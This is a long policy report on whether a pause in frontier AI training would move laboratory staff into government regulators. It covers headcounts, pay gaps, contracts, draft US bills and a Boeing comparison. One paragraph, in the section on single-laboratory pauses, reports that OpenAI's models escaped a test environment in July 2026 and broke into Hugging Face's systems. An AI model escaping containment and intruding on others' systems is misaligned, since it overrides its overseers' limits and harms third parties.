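# Would a Pause in Frontier AI Development Move Laboratory Staff into Government Regulators?

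## The claim, the staff and the regulators

A frontier pause is a halt, voluntary or ordered, to training AI models more capable than existing ones. Companies may keep selling existing products during a pause. The proposal became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, did not pause.

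The idea returned in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and found that they wanted to be able to pause development but did not want a pause yet.

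A pause would leave some laboratory staff without their usual work, and governments are short of people with their skills. Some people therefore expect a pause to move talent from the laboratories into the bodies that oversee them.

### The claim and its opposite

The strongest version of the claim is that a pause would make laboratory staff easier to recruit just as governments needed more of them. A few companies employ most of the people who know how to train the strongest models and find out what those models can do. Governments normally cannot match these companies on pay or on the work itself, since governments do not train frontier models. During a pause the companies would not train them either, so the work would no longer be a reason to stay. Governments would meanwhile need people to check that training had really stopped, examine the models already in use, and write the conditions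 for starting again. The agencies are very small next to laboratories that employ thousands, so even fifty good engineers would change any of them.

The opposite view is that regulators would gain only the few laboratory staff who already wanted to work in public service. Managers would expect the pause to end, and a laboratory that had lost its researchers could not restart quickly, so it would keep them on the payroll and give them work the pause allowed. Those who left anyway could earn more than a government salary at a rival beyond the reach of the pause, a start-up or a private firm that audits AI models.

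Hardly anyone has argued the claim outright in print, but parts of it appear, mostly in work on other questions. On the demand for staff, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a mandatory government test of new models would bind companies only to the extent that the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 letter, argued against any pause because the US government had neither the people nor the technical means to verify that companies had stopped. A supporter of the claim would see the same shortage of people as government jobs to be filled.

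The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest to addressing whether a pause would supply staff to regulators, but his evidence is ambiguous. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, warned that a slowdown could set off a "talent drain" from some of America's most innovative companies. He listed the drain among the harms, next to damage to national security, so he presumably did not expect the people who left to strengthen American agencies. Brookings added that nobody would know whether a six-month halt would end on time, which would make it very hard for companies to plan their hiring. That uncertainty could lead companies either to hoard staff or to let them go.

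These sources are short opinion pieces and a policy paper, and none contains evidence on what staff would do. The claim therefore depends on whether each of its steps holds.

### What a pause would stop

Developers train a frontier model by running one very large computation on a huge body of data, then further rounds of training that shape the model's skills and behaviour. A pause stops this training for any model that would surpass the existing ones. Laboratories still serve current models to customers, keep them secure, sell them and study their faults, so someone who keeps a chatbot online, for example, has as much work at first as before the pause.

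The number of people without work therefore depends on where the government draws the line, a question Brookings listed among its concerns about a moratorium. It asked whether a ban would cover only the training of large systems or also related techniques, some of which might yield powerful AI from smaller systems or less training. If those techniques stay legal, a researcher who specialises in efficient training will have work throughout the pause and will probably become more valuable to the employer.

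Recent American drafts define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A ban on training above that threshold would stop updates to products already on sale and leave many product engineers without work too, whereas a ban on exceeding present capabilities would not.

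### One laboratory, one country or all of them

OpenAI is a recent example of a laboratory pausing alone. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A pause of this kind should free hardly anyone for government, because staff would expect it to be short, and if it dragged on, competitors would still be training and hiring. "Pacing the Frontier" makes a similar point about the companies themselves, that no laboratory can stop alone without losing ground to the others.

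A national pause binds every laboratory in one country, so researchers could not keep training large models by moving to a domestic rival. But as Brookings pointed out, a US moratorium would have no force abroad, where governments and companies would go on investing and creating jobs. Researchers could therefore emigrate to continue their work. A national pause also differs from the restrictions Washington has already used. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. That cut off access to finished models, which would affect sales staff more than the staff who train models.

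An international pause would leave laboratory staff with nearly no lawful way to continue the same work. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. The claim that staff would move to regulators seems strongest under this kind of pause. The need for inspectors would be greatest because each country would want proof that the others had stopped. Laboratories would also have less reason to hold on to researchers whom no rival could put to work, though rivals might still sign them up for when training resumes. However, every participating government would be recruiting from the same few thousand people at once.

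The length of a pause matters as much as its reach. The 2023 letter called for six months. A bill from July 2026, described below, would allow emergency halts of 45 or 90 days. Few people will resign for a two-year government post because of a 45-day order. Brookings expected that as a six-month deadline approached, some people would push to extend the halt, others to lift it, and others for different rules. Staff would have to decide whether to move without knowing which group would prevail.

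### The possible employers in late 2026

The obvious American employer is CAISSI, the US government's AI testing unit, which is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The acronym has since changed to CAISSI, but the bills in Congress mostly use the older name.

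CAISSI is not yet a regulator. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit that reports to the NIST director and acts as industry's main point of contact in government. The leading companies let it evaluate their most capable models before release, and they do so voluntarily. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco and six teams:

- Agent security, which covers the hijacking of AI agents and similar attacks.
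- Applied systems, which measures how AI performs in real use.
- Chemistry and biology.
- Cyber, which tests models' hacking abilities.
- Frontier assessment, which works with the laboratories on tests before release.
- Partnerships, which handles agreements with companies and work on voluntary standards.

The teams consist of software engineers, research engineers and scientists, and specialists in security, biology and measurement. An engineer from a laboratory's evaluation group would recognise most of this work, but someone who makes training runs faster would have to move at least partly into a different kind of work. NIST calls the teams small and gives no headcount with the job descriptions. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

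The government's power over models lies in parts of the Commerce Department other than CAISSI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but that within two weeks the department was taking steps that, combined with others, amount to licensing in practice. Those steps bypassed CAISSI's voluntary agreements and gave CAISSI no authority of its own.

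The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 within its science and technology ministry. It too tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, and it began without statutory powers. It works like a research organisation, with scientists and engineers who test models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities and study whether safeguards hold. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, many for a government body of this kind.

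The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the only regulator of the three. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as technology specialists. An engineer who moved there during a pause would join a body with more legal authority than CAISI or UK AISI, but would probably have fewer colleagues who had trained a large model.

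### The bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed at the start of December. None is law, but all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards and leaves the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's work.
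- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, with government approval before a company may release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. CAISSI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight.

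Only the SAFE AI Act would need a large corps of government testers. Under the other two, much of the new work would go to private verifiers, which are free of civil-service pay limits and would compete with regulators for laboratory staff idled by a pause. That competition may begin before any pause, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned the use of private verifiers, noting that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

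The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. The government could therefore order a pause long before it had evaluator posts to offer. The human-oversight rule might also encourage laboratories to keep their staff. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported, and a rule that people must supervise such work would give the company a reason to retain them.

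The 45- and 90-day halts come from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a full finding. Another 90 days would require a new finding. Each order would stop only one company's model, so other laboratories could keep training and hiring.

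The June discussion draft, also by Obernolte and Trahan, gives the details on staffing and pay. It would authorise $100 million a year for the unit from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and from verifiers. The Commerce Secretary could appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. The draft would also remove a cap of 15 on the technical experts NIST may appoint under its own statute, and would require a yearly report on talent gaps, with recommendations for rotations and fellowships from the private sector.

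But the draft's section establishing the unit would lapse after three years, which is little security for someone leaving a career. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* also describes a clause requiring temporary fellows from outside government to certify that they will not perform inherently governmental functions, meaning decisions that only officials may take. A laboratory researcher on loan could therefore advise on those decisions but not make them. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, contains nothing on pay or staffing.

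### From the laboratory to the regulator

In this report, "idled staff" are laboratory employees whose main work the pause forbids, whether or not they are still paid. They must overcome four obstacles to join a regulator.

Before staff can move to a regulator, the laboratory has to release them, by letting them go or by lending them. Much of their pay comes as restricted stock units (RSUs), company shares that the employer promises and hands over in stages. Employees who leave normally lose any shares they have not yet received, so they may feel they have to stay even if they are free to resign.

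Laboratory staff have to be willing to move to a regulator. In the United States, the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale from GS-1 to GS-15, caps most civil servants' salaries far below what a laboratory pays.

Citizenship rules exclude some laboratory staff from government jobs, and conflict-of-interest law can exclude others, such as a recruit who holds shares in a company the agency oversees. Conflict rules are looser for a Special Government Employee (SGE), whom an agency expects to serve at most 130 days a year.

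Finally, the agency has to hire laboratory staff and clear them before the pause ends. It needs a hiring authority, which is a legal route for appointing someone, and each route has its own rules on speed, pay and eligibility. Many posts also need a security clearance, or official permission to see classified information, which the government grants only after a background investigation. Tech Force, a US programme launched in December 2025, is a recent attempt to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years each.

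Two other terms describe what happens after staff join a regulator, which a headcount does not measure. The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve that industry's interests.

Each share below is a share of the people who got past the step before it. The shares multiply, so if every one were a half, one idle employee in sixteen would end up at a government desk:

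people who start work = idled staff × share released × share willing × share eligible × share hired and cleared before the pause ends

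## Whether laboratories would keep idle staff on full pay

A regulator can take on idle staff only if they resign or the laboratory dismisses them or lends them out. Laboratories can afford to prevent this for a while by keeping staff on full pay, and they have reason to. How long they would do so depends on how many people a pause leaves without work and when managers expect to resume training.

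### How many people would be idle

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable figure. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

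Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, formally employ them. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, found no average headcount in the accounts of DeepMind's British company, only a charge of £1.01 billion for staff costs in 2024. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates 4,013 employees, up from 3,008 in 2025. Revelio reports this as 2.5% growth, but the increase is 33%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

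These headcounts do not separate the people who train new models from everyone else. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), OpenAI planned to hire people for product development, engineering, research and sales, along with some specialists to help businesses use its tools. Many of these hires would still have plenty of work during a pause.

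It seems reasonable to guess that a pause would idle between a fifth and two fifths of all staff, or between 2,800 and 6,900 people across the three laboratories. The lower figure covers the researchers and engineers who plan and run large training jobs, and the higher one adds most of the people who prepare data, software and experiments for them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that the British firm Zeki Data counts 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. The higher guess is a third of that pool, which seems about right because the pool includes engineers who work on existing products.

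### The argument from employees' incentives

The 2023 essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* makes the fullest argument that a laboratory would try hard to keep its idle staff. It concerns a laboratory that pauses voluntarily while others continue.

One argument is that a pause would most affect the people who improve the models' abilities. They tend to have the most status in the company and the longest service, so they can bring colleagues with them in a dispute. They also know the company's methods and would speed up any rival they joined. A laboratory that foresees this would be reluctant to pause, and one that paused anyway would lose people to those that didn't. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 give a sense of the scale, as most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

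Later hiring data support the part about mobility. According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also found that in early 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for each one it lost, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two.

The essay's claim that staff would resist a pause looks weaker now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported at the time. The essay's author expected high-status researchers like them to be the angriest. But they were asking for a way to slow every laboratory at once, and might well object if their own employer stopped alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concluded that Anthropic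 would not slow down by itself.

The argument also needs somewhere for the staff to go, so the threat to leave would be much less frightening under an international pause.

One commenter on the essay raised another objection, that paying experts to stay away from AI development would work only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the same skills, and that AI systems would eventually do much of the work themselves. Both things have started to happen. Research and engineering employment in the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, by Zeki's count, and Anthropic's models already write most of its code. These changes probably matter little over six months, because no newcomer could replace someone who has run several frontier training jobs in that time. Over several years they could make experienced staff much less valuable.

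### What a laboratory would lose by letting them go

Even when no rival can train a stronger model, a laboratory has to plan for training to restart, and rehiring is expensive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a licensing deal with the start-up Character.AI that also brought back its founder, Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher. Shazeer left again for OpenAI in June 2026. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, frequent departures interrupt research programmes, unsettle the people who remain, and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same small group of people.

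A late restart would probably cost a laboratory more than recruiting new staff. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month, and Mowshowitz attributed part of that quarter's slower growth to its models being weaker relative to competitors'. If losing its training staff delayed Anthropic's first new model by two months, and the delay cost it a tenth of its revenue in that time, it would lose about $1.1 billion. That would be enough to pay a fifth of its workforce for six months, as the calculation below shows.

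Departing staff also take secrets with them. DeepMind has embargoed some of its papers for six months to stop competitors benefiting from them, but a researcher who resigns can leave with the same ideas immediately. Axios reported that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants.

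A regulator is a less worrying destination than a rival from this point of view, because it does not build competing models. A laboratory that wanted its people out of competitors' hands might therefore prefer to lend some to the government, perhaps on leave with their shares still vesting, than to see them resign. The 2023 essay does not consider this. Its author thinks that staff would ideally stay at the paused laboratory, and most of the suggested remedies are ways of keeping them there:

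- Giving early notice that a pause is likely, possibly with an internal prediction market on its probability.
- Keeping an up-to-date plan for reorganising the company, so that fewer people end up without a role.
- Offering unhappy staff paid time off, for several years if necessary.
- Agreeing with other companies to pause together.

### Other work inside the laboratory

Laboratories would use paid leave only as a last resort, because most idled staff could do other useful work. A commenter on the essay suggested giving every employee a "pause role" in advance, meaning a project or team to join if training stopped. One commenter thought that large companies rarely redirect much of their workforce within weeks. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time, and that people who keep servers running or clean data do much the same work whatever the models are for. If so, only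 a relatively small number of researchers would be hard to reassign, and they probably have ideas for safety projects that they never had time to pursue.

Product work would absorb the most people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI, which is preparing to list its shares, wants employees to focus on near-term revenue rather than user growth. Engineers who shape a model's behaviour after its main training could move to product work quite easily.

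Researchers might hate being moved to product work, though. Google has reorganised DeepMind around improving and selling Gemini, its main family of models, and a former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" found themselves building products. DeepMind has also reassigned most of the 29 researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold2, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and 13 of them have left since the paper appeared. It's hard to know how much the reassignments contributed to the departures, because some of the researchers moved to other scientific projects rather than to products, and the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned rivals' cash offers and low morale.

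Efficiency work, which makes existing models cheaper to run, is a better fit for the people who train models because it uses many of the same skills. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). At that rate, saving a tenth would be worth about $1.8 billion a year, most of what it costs to employ a fifth of the company's staff. Anthropic has at times wanted more computing capacity than suppliers would sell it, so it could offer the capacity it saved to customers. A strict pause might forbid some of this research, because a method that makes training cheaper also makes the next model easier to build.

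Security and safety teams could take other idle staff. Some replies to the essay proposed moving everyone to safety work, partly because good results might end the pause sooner. But safety work requires its own skills, and only a limited number of people can supervise newcomers. A laboratory with a large safety programme could probably absorb several hundred people, while one with a tiny programme would struggle to find them useful work.

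The staff most likely to be bored during a pause are the specialists in very large training runs and the people who plan the next ones. A government would want some of them to check whether a company was secretly training a model. Their laboratory would want them back as soon as the pause ended, perhaps more than any other staff.

### What it would cost

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, including share awards. If its workforce grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had about 3,300 employees on average in those six months, so the average employee cost roughly $1.9 million a year.

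The table rounds this up to $2 million and compares the cost with 2026 revenue of about $50 billion. That revenue figure adds the first half's $16.3 billion to the third quarter's $16.8 billion and assumes the fourth quarter only matches the third.

| Idled group at Anthropic | Cost of a 6-month pause | Cost of a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of staff (1,060 people) | $1.1 billion, or 2% of 2026 revenue | $4.2 billion, or 8% |
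| Two fifths of staff (2,120 people) | $2.1 billion, or 4% | $8.5 billion, or 17% |

The 24-month percentages compare two years of pay with one year of revenue, so the burden in any one year is half as large. But people who train frontier models surely cost more than the average employee. If they cost twice as much, the most expensive case comes to $17 billion. Anthropic could pay even that, since it had more than $134 billion in cash and similar securities (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

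Much of the cost would be share awards rather than cash. Anthropic's spending on these awards rose by $1.9 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so they made up at least 60% of its personnel costs. Keeping the larger group for two years at average pay would take at most $3.4 billion in cash.

Computing is a much bigger expense. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried, more than six months' pay for the larger idled group. Either side can cancel that contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic ran short of money during a pause, it could therefore save far more by giving up spare computers than by dismissing the people who know how to use them. It could not cancel all of its $637 billion in computing commitments, because many of the contracts can't be ended early. Franzen noted that one equipment lease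 alone comes to about $125 billion over five years.

OpenAI is in a weaker position because it already loses a lot of money. It has not published comparable personnel costs, but if its cost per head matched Anthropic's and it reached its target of 8,000 staff, an idled group of 1,600 to 3,200 people would cost $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion over six months and $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion over two years. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so paying the group for six months would take 3% to 6% of a year's revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on course to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Payroll for the idled group would be a modest part of that, but it would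 depend on investors still being willing to fund OpenAI.

### Laboratories and countries outside the pause

Staff who dislike their new duties, or dislike doing nothing, can also move to a rival laboratory, which is easy if only one company has paused. Researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built, and a rival that is still training models can offer both. Some also believe that their skills will lose value as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. People who think they have only a few good earning years left will be especially impatient with a pause that applies only to their company.

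In a national pause, staff who wanted to join another laboratory would have to go abroad. Europe has France's Mistral AI, which together with Anthropic has gained most from DeepMind's shrinking share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Asia, ByteDance of China, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India have been taking a growing share of the market, according to Zeki. But moving a family to Paris or Tokyo is a much bigger step than changing employers in San Francisco, so an American pause would probably lose fewer people to foreign laboratories than a pause at one company would lose to nearby rivals.

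The laboratories may move people abroad themselves. Revelio estimates that 56% of DeepMind's staff work in North America and most of the rest in northern and western Europe. DeepMind also opened a laboratory in Singapore in November 2025. If an American order covered only training in the United States, Google could keep its London teams working and transfer some of its US-based researchers to join them. Those researchers would still be on Google's payroll but outside the country, so American regulators would have no chance to hire them. An order that covered a company's work worldwide would prevent this.

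Laboratory staff could still leave for start-ups during an international pause. A ban on training models stronger than existing ones would still let a new company train a weaker one, and investors have backed such companies with large sums. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding. Investors might stop providing such sums if they thought the ban would last for years.

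One commenter on the 2023 essay expected a much harsher outcome, in which governments would nationalise the laboratories and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. That would move laboratory staff into government service, but the commenter expected governments to do it to race ahead with military uses of AI, so it is hardly a forecast about regulators.

### Contracts that hold people

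California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, treats nearly all non-compete clauses as void, and since 2024 this has included clauses signed in other states. A paused laboratory there can sue a former employee for taking trade secrets but cannot stop that person from joining a rival, so it has to keep staff by paying them or giving them interesting work.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes for some of its British staff and paying them during the restricted period. That period was reportedly six months for some people working on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers. In a short pause, the non-competes would stop these staff from joining a rival before training restarted.

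Non-compete clauses may help a regulator, because they normally keep someone away from competitors and UK AISI sells nothing that competes with Gemini. A researcher whom DeepMind was paying to stay away from OpenAI could perhaps spend those months at the institute, depending on the contract, but would still be bound by confidentiality. Someone on "garden leave", the British term for a paid notice period spent at home, is still an employee and would usually need permission to take another job. It's also unclear whether a regulator would want an evaluator whose income still came from a company it tests.

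### What companies did when work stopped

The summer of 2026 provides a weak test from within the AI industry. Nolan's account of Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions no idle staff or layoffs. Anthropic had little reason for either, since the export controls did not restrict training and its revenue still grew by about 45% that quarter. OpenAI came slightly closer to idling its researchers after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, when it shut down the unreleased model involved and withdrew it from research use. Researchers who had used the model presumably turned to others.

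Boeing's halt to production of the 737 MAX is a better comparison. Regulators around the world grounded the airliner in March 2019 after two crashes. Boeing kept building it at a slower rate for months, then stopped in January 2020 without knowing when regulators would let it fly again. About 12,000 people worked at the factory in Renton. Boeing said it planned no layoffs or furloughs, and it moved about 3,000 workers to other jobs. It needed the rest for other work on the 737, including looking after some 400 finished aircraft it could not deliver.

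Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems, in Wichita, Kansas, made fuselages for the 737 MAX and earned more than half its revenue from the plane. Spirit announced about 2,800 layoffs in the same month. Boeing had other aircraft to sell and would need its workforce when production resumed, whereas Spirit had lost most of its orders and had few other customers.

A pause in AI training could divide companies in the same way. Laboratories would resemble Boeing, because they would still sell existing models and would want their researchers back. Firms that depend on new training runs, such as data-centre builders and suppliers of human-written data, are more like Spirit. They would probably lay people off first, but few of those people could examine a frontier model for a regulator. But keeping idle staff could be harder for laboratories than it was for Boeing, because a frontier pause might idle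 a fifth or more of a laboratory's staff, while Boeing's idle factory held well under a tenth of its 160,000 employees.

Boeing kept its workers while production was halted for about four months. By the time production resumed in May 2020, the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel, and the company was cutting about 10% of its jobs as customers stopped buying its other aircraft.

### When a laboratory would stop paying

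Something similar could happen to a laboratory in a long pause. Anthropic sells its models at premium prices, and Fried noted that investors were betting it would stay far enough ahead of cheaper alternatives to justify those prices. A ban on exceeding existing models would stop the leaders, but companies behind them could keep training until they caught up. After a year or two, customers might have half a dozen equally good models to choose from, and prices would fall. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, many of them without long-term commitments, so they could leave quickly while Anthropic still had to pay for its computing contracts.

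Investors would press for cuts at that point, and their influence would depend on who controls the company. At Anthropic, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission against its shareholders' interests. Outside shareholders could sell, but they could not easily force layoffs. OpenAI would find it harder to resist because it needs new funding every year and its results last quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections.

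A falling share price would push staff out even if no manager wanted them to go. If shares make up 60% of an employee's pay and their price halves, the employee's pay falls by 30%, though the laboratory can still claim to be paying in full. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought laboratories should therefore pay mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, and another suggested buying shares back from employees. Anthropic has enough cash to buy back the idled group's shares, but OpenAI would find it much harder.

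The length of the pause probably matters most. In a six-month pause with a known restart date, a laboratory would have strong reason to keep nearly everyone. A reasonable guess is that 5% would leave, which is half a year's departures if about 10% of staff leave in an ordinary year. Out of 2,800 to 6,900 idled staff, that would be 140 to 350 people, most of whom would have left anyway. Over two years, ordinary departures alone would come to about 20%. With falling share prices and some layoffs, the total might reach a quarter or a third, or 700 to 2,300 people. In an open-ended pause, laboratories could lose many more staff, and sooner, because managers would have no restart date to keep them for.

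## What a government job pays, and who would accept it

Most people who left a laboratory during a pause would earn less from a government than from any other employer willing to hire them. A few would accept the pay cut anyway, and its size would depend on the country and on how many shares they gave up.

### Pay on both sides

Anthropic's filings give the best figures for laboratory pay. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. The first-half accounts suggest about $1.9 million a year. Kabir's figure is lower partly because it divides the bill by the headcount at the end of the quarter, and Anthropic was hiring quickly. Both figures value share awards at roughly their price when granted, so employees whose shares have since risen have gained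 much more.

The best guide to pay at OpenAI is the accounts that its British subsidiary has to file. The subsidiary had 110 employees on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Star researchers can earn far more. Meta reportedly offered one of them $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*).

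General Schedule salaries stop at $197,200 in 2026. NIST sets its own pay bands, but they have about the same maximum, and Tech Force salaries also stay around or below it. An agency can pay up to $253,100 through "critical position pay", an exception for posts that need extremely rare skills. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, must approve each of these posts, and the law allows only 800 across the government. The June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would raise the limit to $292,300, the Vice President's official salary.

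UK AISI pays well by British civil-service standards. In 2025 it advertised posts for research scientists and engineers at £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. About half of that was a technical-talent allowance added to the normal civil-service salary. The EU AI Office hires many of its technology specialists on temporary contracts, with basic pay of roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month. Staff who move from another country usually receive a further 16%, and they pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. Senior posts pay more. In 2024 the office advertised for a lead scientific adviser at about €14,000 a month.

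| Employer | Annual pay or cost per person |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, average cost, third quarter of 2026 | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI's British subsidiary, average cost, 2025 | £2.3 million |
| US agency, top of GS-15, 2026 | $197,200 |
| US agency, critical position pay, 2026 | up to $253,100 |
| US agency under the June draft | up to $292,300 |
| UK AISI, technical posts, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
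| EU AI Office, contract specialists | roughly €50,000 to €100,000 |

The laboratory figures include payroll taxes and benefits, so they overstate what employees receive, but only by a small amount compared with the pay gaps. Governments could close the gaps for only a few people. Hiring fifty engineers at the average cost of an Anthropic employee would take $64 million a year, nearly two thirds of the $100 million that the June draft would authorise for the whole unit.

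### The choice as an inequality

A researcher who cares about more than money might still accept a government job. In a simple model, the researcher moves if

G + W + C > p × (L + S) + (1 − p) × O

Each term covers two years, in dollars before tax:

- G is government pay.
- W is the value of the work to the researcher, meaning the largest pay cut they would accept in order to do it.
- C is the effect of the government job on later earnings.
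- p is the chance that the laboratory would keep the researcher on for the two years.
- L is the laboratory's cash salary.
- S is the value of the shares that would vest in that time, which the researcher loses by leaving.
- O is the best offer from another private employer.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic earns $500,000 a year in cash and has $4 million in unvested RSUs, half of which would vest over the two years. The average employee can't be earning much more than that in cash, since shares make up at least 60% of the company's personnel costs. The RSU holding is modest for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted about 1.03 billion unvested RSUs, or $16 million per employee at the listing price of $83. That average is a poor guide to any one person's holdings, because early employees own much more than recent ones.

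So L is $1 million, S is $2 million, and G, at the top of the General Schedule, is about $0.4 million. The table shows how much the work and the later career gains would have to be worth for the researcher to move.

| Case | Value of the alternative | Government pay | W + C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps paying | $3.0 million | $0.4 million | $2.6 million |
| The laboratory lays the researcher off, and the best other offer is $400,000 a year | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
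| The laboratory grants leave and the shares keep vesting | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

If the laboratory keeps paying the researcher during a pause, they would have to value the government job at $1.3 million a year beyond its salary to accept it. Raising that salary to the Vice President's level would add only $0.2 million over two years. Without the shares, the two-year threshold would fall from $2.6 million to $0.6 million.

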